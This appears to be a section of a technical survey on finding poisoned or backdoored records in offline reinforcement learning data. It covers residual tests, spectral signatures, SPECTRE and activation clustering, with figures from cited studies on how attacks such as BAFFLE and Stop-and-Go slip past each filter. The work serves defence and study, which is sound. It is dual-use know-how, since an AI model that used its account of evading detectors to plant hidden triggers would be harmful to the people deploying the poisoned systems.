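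The stealthy attacker keeps each false next state about as far from the truth as the clean model's own prediction error, which limits the damage. Hu and colleagues also tried building the poison with a substitute model, but in their main tests the attacker knew the defender's model exactly. In those tests, the return fell by 8% in the pushing task and 11% for the humanoid, but by 25% for a simulated running dog. The attack has no trigger, so these losses occur in normal operation. A backdoor attacker could also try to keep changes within the model's normal error, but the victim agent would still have to detect the trigger.

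When Hu and colleagues left out the 20% of records with the largest residuals in each round of the humanoid's training, the attack did more damage. They suspect that the poison causes the filter to remove clean records. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports a similar result for models that predict numbers, as dynamics and reward models do. Against the stealthiest attack, most of the defences tested were worse than no defence.

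### Rewards and value estimates

The same method works for rewards. The defender trains a model g to predict the reward and scores each record by

e_r = |r − g(s, a)|

In the standard half-cheetah task, the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so a defender can check recorded rewards against the robot's speed without training a model. BAFFLE writes the 75th-percentile reward into every poisoned record. If that reward is 5, it is off by about 3 when the robot was moving at 2, but nearly correct when the robot was moving at about 5, so the faster record passes. The test would catch poisoned records of slow steps but miss many of the fast ones. It would also miss attacks that don't change the rewards.

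A learned reward model does badly when rewards are rare. In a maze where the only reward is at the exit, a model that predicts zero everywhere is almost always right, and the records with the largest errors are the successes. If the model is fitted to poisoned data, it can also learn to predict a high reward when the trigger is present, so the poisoned records have small errors and go undetected.

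A defender can also rank records by the size of their TD error, which combines the reward with the estimated value of the next state. This is likely to work better for falsified next states than for falsified rewards. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) added random noise to 30% of the hopper's transitions and examined r + γV(s′), the target that the value estimate is trained to match. Corrupted next states produced many extreme targets, while corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution, probably because V(s′) sums many future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 3 per step gives a value of about 300, so adding 2 to one reward changes the target by less than 1%.

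Yang and colleagues also trained several value networks and found that their estimates differed more for corrupted records than for clean ones. They used these differences to reduce the influence of suspicious records rather than delete them.

TD errors have an awkward connection to learning. For a loss of half the squared TD error, with the target held fixed, the gradient is

∇L = −(TD error) × ∇Q(s, a)

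so a record with twice the TD error pulls about twice as hard on the network. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this to choose where to attack, adding noise to each record in proportion to its TD error. In their most damaging test on CQL, this cut the Walker2D return from 3,718 to 681, compared with 929 when every targeted record had the same noise limit. Deleting records with large TD errors would remove many of the most heavily altered ones. It would also remove clean records that still have a lot to teach, such as the first success in a maze. Qiu and colleagues write that their attack evades statistical and spectral defences, but they report no detection experiment.

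Training on the poisoned data also weakens this test, because CQL and IQL reduce TD errors on poisoned records as well as clean ones. If a value network has fully learned the backdoor, its errors on the poisoned records may be small.

### Windows and whole episodes

Some oddities show up only over several steps. A defender can summarise a short window of a trajectory by its averages, slopes and variability, then look for unusual summaries. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, can also score a window x by its reconstruction error:

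e = ‖x − decode(encode(x))‖²

Outlier tests could expose a trigger that switches on abruptly or a burst of strange actions, but they also flag unpoisoned events such as recoveries from a stumble, sudden turns and sensor dropouts. An autoencoder trained on enough poisoned windows may learn to reconstruct them too, in which case it would not flag them.

A sequence model can predict each action from the preceding states, actions and rewards. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, train such a model on the corrupted data itself and convert each prediction error δ into a z-score:

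z = (δ − μ_δ) / σ_δ

If the score is too high, they replace the recorded action with the predicted one. In a test with corrupted actions, the corrected actions moved steadily closer to the originals. This relies on the corruption being hard to predict. A backdoor consistently pairs its trigger with bad actions so that the victim can learn the connection, which means a sequence model can learn it too. They tested random and adversarial noise but not backdoors.

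To judge a whole trajectory, the defender has to combine the scores of its steps. Suppose clean steps score 1, poisoned steps score 10, and an episode of 1,000 steps contains 20 poisoned ones. The average rises only from 1 to 1.18, while a clumsy but clean episode might average 2. The maximum rises to 10, but a single sensor glitch could also raise it that far. CUSUM keeps a running sum of the scores, subtracting ν + k from each and never letting the sum fall below zero. With ν and k both set to 1, it reaches 160 if the 20 poisoned steps are consecutive. If they are 50 steps apart, it never exceeds 8, the same as for a single glitch, so CUSUM helps only when the poisoned steps are close together.

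Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on the lunar lander. They fitted each to 30 clean trajectories, then tested it on nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes of each. They compared faulty steps with clean steps from the same point in an episode.

| Detector | Average AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics residual | 0.874 | 38% |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 38% |
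| Density of nearby data | 0.730 | 61% |
| Disagreement between dynamics models | 0.720 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% |
| Divergence from similar trajectories | 0.539 | 74% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% |

Even the best detector would have a precision of about 2.5% at a poisoning rate of 1%. Performance also varied widely between faults, which the averages do not show. Several detectors were almost perfect when the readings shifted abruptly to a new range, but when each state was a real one from a few steps earlier, the best AUROC was 0.697, with a false-positive rate of 85%. A trigger made of values that also occur in normal data would presumably be hard to find for the same reason.

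Scores also drifted during clean episodes, where the divergence detector's scores separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812. A defender who used a single threshold for the whole dataset could end up deleting mostly the ends of episodes.

### Rare behaviour and coverage

Outlier tests penalise rarity, but a policy may depend on rare records. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues attack this dependence directly. They measure how well a dataset covers a policy's behaviour by

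C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d(s, a) is how often the policy being learned would take action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is how often that pair appears in the data. A large C means that the policy relies on something the data rarely shows. Over a sequence of l steps, the ratio can be as high as C^l, and the limit on the error in the value estimates grows with it:

value error ≤ 2 R_max C^l κ / (1 − γ)

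Here R_max is the largest possible reward and κ is the error in fitting the data. If C is 2, the limit for a five-step sequence is 16 times that for a single step. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller. The formula covers only sequences that still appear in the data, so it applies when a behaviour becomes scarcer but not when it disappears.

The attack groups similar state-action pairs into a small number of clusters (eight for Walker2D) and writes each five-step sequence as a list of cluster labels, merging repeats. For example, a long straight drive becomes one label, and a turn may become three. The attacker finds the rarest patterns and slightly alters their states and actions until they match common ones. Each change can be at most 5% of the largest value in the original state or action.

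Zhou and colleagues altered 1% of the data for three simulated robots and a simulated car, and trained four algorithms on each dataset. Returns fell by 83% on average when they clustered the raw data, and by 90% when they clustered features from a policy already trained on the clean data. The attack uses no trigger, and policies trained on the altered data perform badly all the time.

The detection experiment used a higher poisoning rate of 5% and applied GradCon, an anomaly detector that uses the gradients a record produces in a neural network. Across the three robot datasets, it averaged 7.8% precision, 24.8% recall and an F1 score of 12.5%. The reported F1 score for clean data was almost the same, at 12.0%. Flagging records at random would give a precision of 5%, so the detector did only slightly better than chance.

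This is only one detector, and a dynamics test might do better. The 5% limit is relative to the largest reading in the state, so if one joint velocity is 10, the attacker can move every reading by up to 0.5. For a joint angle, 0.5 radians is about 29 degrees. A jump of that size in 0.05 seconds implies an extra 10 radians per second, which a consistency check could well catch. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking sequences for plausibility but do not test the idea.

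Their results also suggest that an outlier filter could cause some of the same harm as the attack by deleting rare patterns, although they did not test this. Suppose a recovery manoeuvre makes up 0.1% of the data, but a good policy would spend 1% of its time on it, a ratio of 10. A filter that removes nine-tenths of those records raises the ratio to about 100. The filter would probably do less harm than the attack, because Zhou and colleagues found that deleting the rare sequences did less damage than turning them into common ones. A defender could check for this by clustering the data in the same way and counting each pattern before and after filtering. If a pattern has almost disappeared, someone should inspect the deleted records before training.

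## Spectral signatures

A trigger that passes outlier tests on the raw data may still be detectable in the activations of a policy that has learned to respond to it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a filter for image classifiers based on this idea. Applying the filter to offline reinforcement learning requires several choices that class labels determine in classification.

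### The algorithm

Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of 5,000. Their attacker takes, say, 250 pictures of aeroplanes, adds a coloured pixel or small shape to each, labels them as birds and puts them in the training data. A network trained on this data learns to call marked aeroplanes birds. The defender, who does not know the mark, follows these steps:

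1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run the n records of one class through the network and save the activations h₁, …, hₙ of a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the mean activation h̄ from each.
4. Find v, the direction in which the centred activations vary most. If they form the rows of a matrix, v is the matrix's top right singular vector.
5. Score each record by its squared projection onto v.
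6. Delete the highest-scoring records, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
7. Do the same for the other classes, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The score in step 5 is

τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned, and the poisoned activations lie 10 units from the clean ones along v. The mean is then 0.5 units from the clean activations and 9.5 from the poisoned ones. If we ignore other variation, a clean record scores 0.25 and a poisoned one about 90.

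In one run with 250 poisoned images labelled as birds, the filter missed 57, too few to plant the backdoor again. The retrained network called marked images birds 2.0% of the time, compared with 74.2% before filtering and 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. In most other runs, the filter missed fewer than ten. It failed when applied to raw pixels. Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the mark because the mark alone is enough to predict the label.

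### How far apart the activations must be

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the clean mean μ_c and the poisoned mean μ_p are far enough apart:

‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned activations in any direction. When the condition holds, some threshold on the projection has less than a fraction ε of the clean records above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned records below it. For a finite sample, the constant rises from 6 to 10 and the sample must be large enough. Tran and colleagues call the choice of constants somewhat arbitrary.

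A small ε makes the condition harder to meet for two reasons. One is that rare poison adds little variance. If the means are a distance D apart, the poison adds

ε(1 − ε)D²

to the variance along the line between them. That is 0.09D² at 10% poisoning but only 0.0099D² at 1%. If the clean activations vary more than this in some other direction, v may point that way instead.

The other reason is false alarms. When only 1% of records are poisoned, the threshold has to leave about 99% of the clean ones unflagged. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees only that at most σ²/t² of the clean records lie more than t from their mean along a given direction. Limiting that fraction to ε requires t = σ/√ε, which is 3.2σ at 10% poisoning and 10σ at 1%. The full condition requires the means to be 7.7σ apart at 10%, 11σ at 5% and 24.5σ at 1%.

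These distances are sufficient but not always necessary. In one of the paper's examples, marked aeroplanes moved the mean activation of the bird class by 6.2. If there were 500 of them among 5,000 birds, as in the paper's main illustration, the means of the marked aeroplanes and the clean birds were about 68 apart. The largest standard deviation of the clean activations works out at about 17, so the means were roughly 4σ apart, half of what the condition requires. Even so, the top singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second was 1,207, which suggests that the trigger determined the top direction.

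Attacks can often succeed with a small ε. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that backdoors in models of source code worked every time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the top direction is in many cases the wrong one for finding poisoned examples. They repeated the image test with marked trucks labelled as deer. The spectral filter removed 471 poisoned images when there were 500, 103 when there were 250, and none when there were 125.

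Their remedy is to rescale the activations first, a step called *whitening*. Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of records are poisoned and lie 6 units away in the second direction. The poison adds 0.0475 × 36, or 1.7, to the variance there. The total of 2.7 is far below 100, so the spectral filter scores records along the first direction, where the poisoned ones don't stand out. Dividing the activations in each direction by their clean standard deviation, 10 and 1, changes the variances to 1 and 2.7, so the filter now scores records along the second direction, where the poisoned ones do stand out.

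Whitening requires the covariance of the clean records, which the defender has only in a mixture with poisoned ones. Using the covariance of the mixture would set both variances to 1 and hide the difference. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which repeatedly discard the records that distort the estimate most, to get a clean mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂. It then computes

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

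The number of records the estimators need grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 dimensions and only about 5,000 images per class, far too few, so SPECTRE first projects the activations onto their top k singular vectors. No fixed k worked in every test. The filter missed all the poison in at least one test with k = 20, and 96% of it in at least one test with k = 100. With an automatic rule for choosing k, the filter removed 98% of the poison on average and at least 87% in every test.

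The final step replaces the squared projection with a *quantum entropy score*:

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

where Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened records, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue and I is the identity matrix. If α is 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, so that several directions contribute but those with the most excess variance count most.

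They also tested a trigger split across three pixels. Each poisoned training image has one of the three pixels, which spreads the poison over several directions. The attacker shows all three at once to activate the backdoor.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed by spectral filter | Removed by SPECTRE | Backdoor success, no filter | After spectral filter | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
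| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 249 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 122 | 63% | 83% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 486 | 99% | 97% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 241 | 91% | 37% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 122 | 62% | 35% | 0.0% |

With 125 training images carrying a one-pixel trigger, the backdoor worked better after spectral filtering than before. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing clean images of deer and leaving the poisoned images.

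SPECTRE also fails sometimes. With other pairs of classes and 125 three-pixel images, it removed no poisoned images in two cases and only one in a third, where the backdoor still worked 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the clean and poisoned activations had merged before the layer they examined. The theory behind the robust estimators also assumes that clean activations follow a Gaussian distribution and that the defender knows ε. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE's accuracy on one image dataset never exceeded 50%, even though it was run only on the class that contained the poison. The attack in that paper targets small synthetic datasets condensed from larger ones, so the result may not apply to ordinary data.

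### Choosing groups without classes

Splitting the CIFAR-10 training set by class label raises the poisoned fraction ε tenfold, because the 250 poisoned images are 0.5% of the whole set but 5% of the class they join. A half-cheetah's action is six continuous numbers, so there is no label to split by.

A defender could divide the actions into bins. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) did this in *Stop-and-Go* for a self-driving car controller that they had trained by reinforcement learning and then backdoored. They split 80,000 genuine samples and 800 trigger samples into acceleration and deceleration, then computed spectral scores within each set. The trigger samples' scores fell within the genuine range. The researchers had chosen triggers that resembled normal traffic, so the coarse bins may not be the reason for the overlap.

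Finer bins soon hold few transitions. Splitting the action for each of the half-cheetah's six joints into three ranges makes 729 bins, which average about 1,370 transitions each in a dataset of a million. Binning also raises ε only if the attacker keeps using similar actions. In BAFFLE the bad action depends on the state, so the poison may be scattered across many bins, raising ε only slightly in any of them.

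Records can also be grouped into bins by estimated value. If the attacker gives poisoned records high rewards and the value network learns them, those records may gather in the upper bins. The upper bins also hold the best clean records, and a filter that deletes a fixed share of every bin would remove some of these clean records even if the dataset contained no poison.

The simplest choice is to pool the whole dataset. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) did this with models that generate names for pieces of code. Their output is a sequence of words, so there were no classes in that setting either. In one test on Java code with 1% poisoning, the paper's version of the filter found 99.6% of the poison. Pooling can therefore work, but it leaves ε at its value for the whole dataset and keeps all the clean variation.

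### Choosing a network, a layer and a budget

Many offline algorithms train both an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. The actor receives only the state, so its activations can reveal a trigger but not whether the recorded action fits that state. A critic that estimates Q(s, a) receives both the state and the action, so its activations could in principle reflect the combination of a trigger and a bad action. But its last layers only need to produce a value, and a poisoned record with a high reward may produce activations there much like those of a good clean record. Behaviour cloning has no critic, so the defender must use the actor or train a critic separately, which requires rewards.

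In theory, a filter that searches along straight lines should do better in later layers, where the data may curve less. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how far the data for a class of traffic signs curves away from a flat space. For stop signs, their measure fell from 0.22 at the input to 0.04 in the last layer. Tran and colleagues got their best average results near the end of the network, but they could compare layers because they knew which images were poisoned.

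The activations that best expose poison can also depend on the trigger. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested a backdoor that adds the word "new" to the correct name, so the malicious output depends on the input, much as BAFFLE's bad action depends on the state. They compared the model's overall summary of the code with the separate summaries it uses to choose each output word. With a fixed trigger and 5% poisoning on Java code, the overall summary exposed 48% of the poison and the word-by-word summaries exposed 99.8%. When the trigger varied between examples, the overall summary exposed 98.6% and the word-by-word summaries 6.7%.

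A defender could plant a trigger in a copy of the dataset and see which layer exposes it, but the results for code suggest that the same layer might not expose the attacker's trigger.

The budget also depends on a guess at ε. Guessing too high limits precision, as in the earlier example, and guessing too low limits recall. If a defender with a million transitions assumes 1% and the true rate is 10%, the filter deletes 15,000 records when 100,000 are poisoned, so recall cannot exceed 15%. In their BAFFLE experiments, Gong and colleagues took activations from the second-to-last layer of the policy's network and set the budget to 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records. This avoided the problem, but a real defender would not know the true number.

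### When skill matters more than the trigger

Mixed-quality data causes a further problem because a difference between behaviour policies can add more variance than a trigger. Suppose two policies each produced half of a dataset, and their mean activations are a distance D_p apart. By the same formula as for poison, the difference between them adds 0.5 × 0.5 × D_p², or 0.25D_p², to the variance. A trigger in 5% of the records, with a separation of D_t, adds 0.05 × 0.95 × D_t², or 0.0475D_t². If the two separations are perpendicular and nothing else varies, the trigger sets the top direction only when

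D_t / D_p > √(0.25 / 0.0475) ≈ 2.3

The trigger must therefore separate activations about 2.3 times as far as the policy's identity does. At 10% poisoning the ratio is 1.7, and at 1% it is 5. These ratios are illustrative rather than measured. Real activations also vary with speed, posture and other factors, and the two separations may not be perpendicular.

If the trigger's effect on the activations is too small, the filter scores records along the line between the two policies. If the poison is also spread evenly over both policies' data and does not shift activations along that line, poisoned records score no higher than clean ones. Deleting 7.5% of the data (1.5 times ε) would then remove about 7.5% of the poison, the same as deleting records at random.

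The problem is worse when policies contribute unequal shares of the data. If an expert produced 5% of a dataset and a novice produced the rest, the mean activation is close to the novice's records and far from the expert's. The expert's records then stand out as a 5% poisoning would, and the removal budget is large enough to delete them all.

In a related test with images, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets, which increased the variation within the class, and added marked cars labelled as pets. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. But a classifier doesn't need to represent the difference between cats and dogs when both have the same label. A policy trained on expert and novice data is more likely to represent the difference between the two, because it has to predict different actions in the states where each was recorded.

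### More directions or separate policies

Using more singular vectors would help if only a few directions have more variance than the trigger's. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi replaced v with the top ten directions and scored each record by the length of its projection onto all of them:

score = √( Σⱼ ((h − h̄) · vⱼ)² )

Suppose D_p is 10 and D_t is 15 in the example above. The difference between the policies adds 25 to the variance and the trigger adds 10.7, so the first direction separates the policies. Every record, clean or poisoned, lies 5 units from the mean along this direction, so the squared score using it alone is 25 for every record. Along the second direction, clean records lie 0.75 units from the mean and poisoned records lie 14.25 units from it. With both directions, the squared score is about 26 for a clean record and 228 for a poisoned one.

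Medium-replay data comes from a policy that kept changing as it learned, so many directions may separate the stages of training. Each extra direction used in the filter also adds more clean variation. In the tests on code, using more than one direction often raised recall sharply, but adding directions did not always improve recall.

SPECTRE's whitening should reduce the difference between two common policies, since that difference is part of the clean covariance. It could also magnify a rare clean behaviour, such as recovery from a stumble, just as it magnifies a trigger. Two policies may also produce two separate clusters of activations, which would violate the method's Gaussian assumption.

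Neither method helps much if the clean and poisoned activations overlap. PiDAn reports results for a classifier that was given labels showing which images were poisoned. For three types of traffic sign, it distinguished poisoned images from clean ones with only 68% to 77% accuracy. A filter without labels is unlikely to do better with the same activations.

Another approach is to group the trajectories by behaviour policy first. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and Du, 2025) starts with random groups and clones a policy from each. It then moves every trajectory to the group whose cloned policy is most likely to have chosen its actions, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The results were scored from 0, for groups unrelated to the true policies, to 1, for a perfect match. On medium-expert data, the method scored 0.99 for the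 half-cheetah and the hopper and 0.94 for Walker2D.

After grouping, the defender would subtract each group's mean and find the top direction of the residuals. This removes the 0.25D_p² term from the example, so a weaker trigger could determine the top direction. If the attacker had altered only one policy's data, grouping would also raise ε in that group from 5% to 10%.

Medium-expert data is an easy case because it comes from two distinct policies. The method scored only 0.12 on a navigation task where the policies' actions conflicted only near the start. Hu, Wang and Du also proved that several groupings can fit the same data equally well and that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known efficient method solves every case. They did not test poisoned data.

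Grouping could also hide an attack. If the attacker contributed whole trajectories from a policy trained to fail, the method might put them all in one group. Subtracting that group's mean would remove the difference between poisoned and clean records, so the spectral filter would find nothing unusual. A defender who groups trajectories should inspect any small or unfamiliar group before filtering within it.

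## Activation clustering

Activation clustering looks for a separate group of poisoned records, whereas a spectral filter looks for a direction along which they stand out. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method for image and text classifiers. In one of the paper's test attacks, the attacker puts a small sticker on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network gives a marked stop sign and a real speed limit sign the same label, but it relies on different features for each, and this difference should show in the activations.

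### Splitting each class in two

As in spectral filtering, the defender starts with the activations of a temporary network, here from its last hidden layer. The defender then takes one class at a time and compresses each record's activations to ten numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions that vary as independently of one another as possible. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well.

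The next step is k-means, with k set to 2. The algorithm places two centres among the records, assigns each record to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its records, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. On handwritten digits with 10% poisoning, this separated clean from poisoned images with an F1 score of 99.96%. The same procedure on raw pixels scored 15.8%.

K-means with k = 2 always returns two clusters, whether or not the data contains poison, so detection depends on the rule that decides whether one of the clusters is poisoned. The split can also be wrong. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned activations do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

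### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

The quickest rule compares cluster sizes. If 15% of a class is poisoned and k-means isolates the poison, the two clusters hold about 15% and 85% of the records, while clean classes tend to split more evenly. A defender who thinks an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class would flag any cluster smaller than that.

Another rule uses the *silhouette score*, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For record i,

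s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Here a(i) is the mean distance from record i to the others in its own cluster, and b(i) is the mean distance to the records in the nearest other cluster. The score for the whole split is the average over all records. It lies between −1 and 1, and a high value suggests that two clusters describe the data well.

Suppose six records have one activation each, with values 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11. K-means puts the first four in one cluster and the last two in the other. For the record at 3, a is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2 and b is (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5, so s is 5.5/7.5, or 0.73. The average s over all six records is 0.84. If the values were evenly spaced at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, k-means would still split them in the middle, and the average s would be 0.51.

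Chen and colleagues suggest flagging a class when its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, and even the evenly spaced example exceeds that. Their scores are lower, probably because they used ten dimensions, where spread in the other directions increases both a and b. A threshold that suits one network may therefore be useless for another, and Chen and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from trusted clean data where possible. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the scores of image sets with and without backdoor samples overlapped, and that many clean sets had some of the highest scores.

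The slowest rule is to retrain. The defender deletes a suspicious cluster, trains a new network on the rest and uses it to classify the deleted records:

retraining score = (records given their recorded label) / (records given the most common other label)

A network that has never seen marked stop signs labelled as speed limits should classify them as stop signs, so a score below 1 indicates poison. Chen and colleagues tried all three rules on clean and poisoned versions of ten classes, including these four:

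| Class | Smaller cluster, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Retraining score, clean | Retraining score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4s | 30% | 15% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Speed limit signs | 37% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0.13 |
| Warning signs | 45% | 29% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Negative film reviews | 44% | 9% | 0.07 | 0.30 | 315.5 | 0.01 |

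The poisoned warning signs split 29/71, almost exactly like the clean 4s, and their silhouette score was the same with and without poison. Only retraining identified them as poisoned, and it also gave the correct result for the other nine classes.

Once the defender identifies a poisoned cluster, the simplest remedy is to delete it and train again from scratch. Chen and colleagues also tried giving the poisoned digits their correct labels and continuing to train the same network. This removed the backdoor in 14 passes over the relabelled records, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. Relabelling is harder in offline reinforcement learning, because the defender would have to supply a good action and correct the reward if the attacker had falsified it.

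### Early tests on reinforcement learning agents

Activation clustering did badly in its first tests on reinforcement learning agents. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in an agent while it was learning the Atari game Breakout, by altering the states, actions and rewards that passed between the game and the agent. The trigger, a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of the screen, made the agent choose a particular action. They poisoned only 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or 0.025%.

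To test activation clustering, Kiourti and colleagues collected activations for the attacker's target action from a sample in which 10% of the images carried the trigger. Even at this much higher rate, k-means placed the poisoned images inside one of two clusters of clean images. The two clusters apparently corresponded to two kinds of situation in which the agent chose that action. With k = 3, the poisoned images formed their own cluster, but the researchers recognised it only because they knew which images were poisoned.

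In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang and colleagues attacked a self-driving car controller on a simulated circular road. They trained the controller online to smooth out traffic jams, then retrained it on a fixed mixture of genuine samples and trigger samples. The triggers were plausible combinations of speeds and distances. In one attack, the car is travelling at about 4 m/s, just over 2 metres behind a vehicle moving at half that speed. The controller accelerates into the vehicle instead of braking.

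K-means did not separate the trigger samples from the genuine ones. The silhouette score was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data, so a test with a threshold of 0.15 would have flagged both. The paper's spectral test, described earlier, also failed to separate 800 trigger samples from 80,000 genuine ones. With those sample counts, the poison could hardly have changed the average silhouette score unless it changed how k-means split the data. Even if all 800 trigger samples scored a perfect 1 and the genuine samples' scores stayed the same, the average would rise only from 0.74 to 0.743.

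Both studies concern agents trained online, where the defender may have no fixed dataset to clean. Kiourti and colleagues pointed out that an agent retrained after filtering must return to the environment, where it may encounter new poison. An offline learner avoids this problem because it trains only on the filtered dataset. The second stage of *Stop-and-Go* is closer to the offline case because the controller learns from a fixed set of recorded samples and actions.

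Later tests of activation clustering also gave poor results. *BLAST* (2025), which presents an attack on teams of cooperating agents, sorted 28,000 clean and 950 poisoned samples into six sets by action, but clustering could not separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones. Gong and colleagues had little success with the method on offline datasets.

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) applied activation clustering to code-completion models in *You Autocomplete Me*. They helped the defender by supplying some of the attacker's own files. Recall was between 73% and 100%, but the false-positive rate was between 34% and 88%. If 1% of the data were poisoned, even the best of these results, 100% recall with 34% false positives, would mean a precision of about 3%.

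### What the two clusters contain in control data

These failures may occur because control data contains groups even without poison. Groups within an image class did not prevent detection, as with the merged cats and dogs in the spectral tests. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, clustering still found the poison almost perfectly. A running robot's policy, however, has to distinguish landing from flying through the air because they require different actions, so its activations may form separate groups for the two.

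Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, recorded 5,000 steps from a well-trained half-cheetah policy with no backdoor and clustered the robot's states. The states fell into ten groups that followed one another in a regular cycle. For example, one group contained landings on the front leg and another, moments when the body leaned backwards. It is an inference from these state clusters that a policy's activations would group in the same way.

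Two studies make activation clustering more plausible for control policies. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) found 17 clusters in the second-to-last layer of a policy that drives a car out of a valley, or 42 when the activations were compressed first. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (Qi, Yin and Yang, 2024) studied policies cloned from images. The image features clustered by action in a lunar landing game, and by the object's position and angle relative to its target in tasks where a robot pushed or stacked objects.

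The clusters could also reflect which behaviour policy generated the data, though this is a guess. An actor network receives only the state, so it can separate two behaviour policies only where they reach different states. Expert and novice half-cheetah policies would usually do so, because the expert runs much faster.

K-means minimizes the variance within clusters, so it tends to separate such groups rather than isolate a rare trigger. In the earlier example, two behaviour policies are equally common and the trigger appears in 5% of the records. The policies account for a variance of 25 and the trigger for 10.7, so k-means splits the records by policy.

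ICA narrows the gap between splitting by policy and splitting by trigger, because it normally rescales every component to the same variance. If the remaining variance in each direction is 1, splitting by policy removes 25/26, or 96%, of the variance in its component, and splitting by trigger removes 10.7/11.7, or 91%. Clustering therefore still favors the policy split, but by a small margin.

### Why the size rule fails

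If k-means splits the data by behaviour policy or by phase of the stride, the cluster sizes do not help identify the poison. In a medium-expert dataset, two clusters of equal size would look clean even if both contained poison. If an expert had supplied only 10% of the data, the size rule would flag the expert's records, much as a spectral filter would.

The phases of a stride also contain unequal numbers of steps. In the half-cheetah recordings of Yasui and colleagues, the smallest of the ten groups held 5% of the steps and the largest held 15%. Four groups, which together held 24% of the steps, belonged to a longer stride that the robot took when it leaned too far back to return directly to its usual cycle.

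Suppose k-means put those four groups in one cluster and everything else in the other. A defender who allowed for up to 25% poisoning would flag the smaller cluster, and deleting it would remove the examples of how to continue running from that posture. If 5% of all records were poisoned, spread evenly over both clusters, the deletion would remove 24% of the poison and 24% of the clean data, leaving the poisoning rate at 5%.

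The silhouette score would probably not prevent this mistake. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026), a follow-up study of three simulated robots, reports average scores between 0.42 and 0.69 on clean data. These scores come from two-dimensional maps of the robots' movements with more than two clusters, so they can't be compared directly with a threshold for activations. But they show that ordinary running can form well-separated groups.

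The retraining rule has a different weakness. Deleting half of the handwritten 4s leaves the other half for the new network to learn from, but if a deleted cluster contains every landing in the dataset, the new policy has none to learn from and may predict their recorded actions badly even though they are clean. A defender who treats a large prediction error as evidence of poison would then delete the landings permanently.

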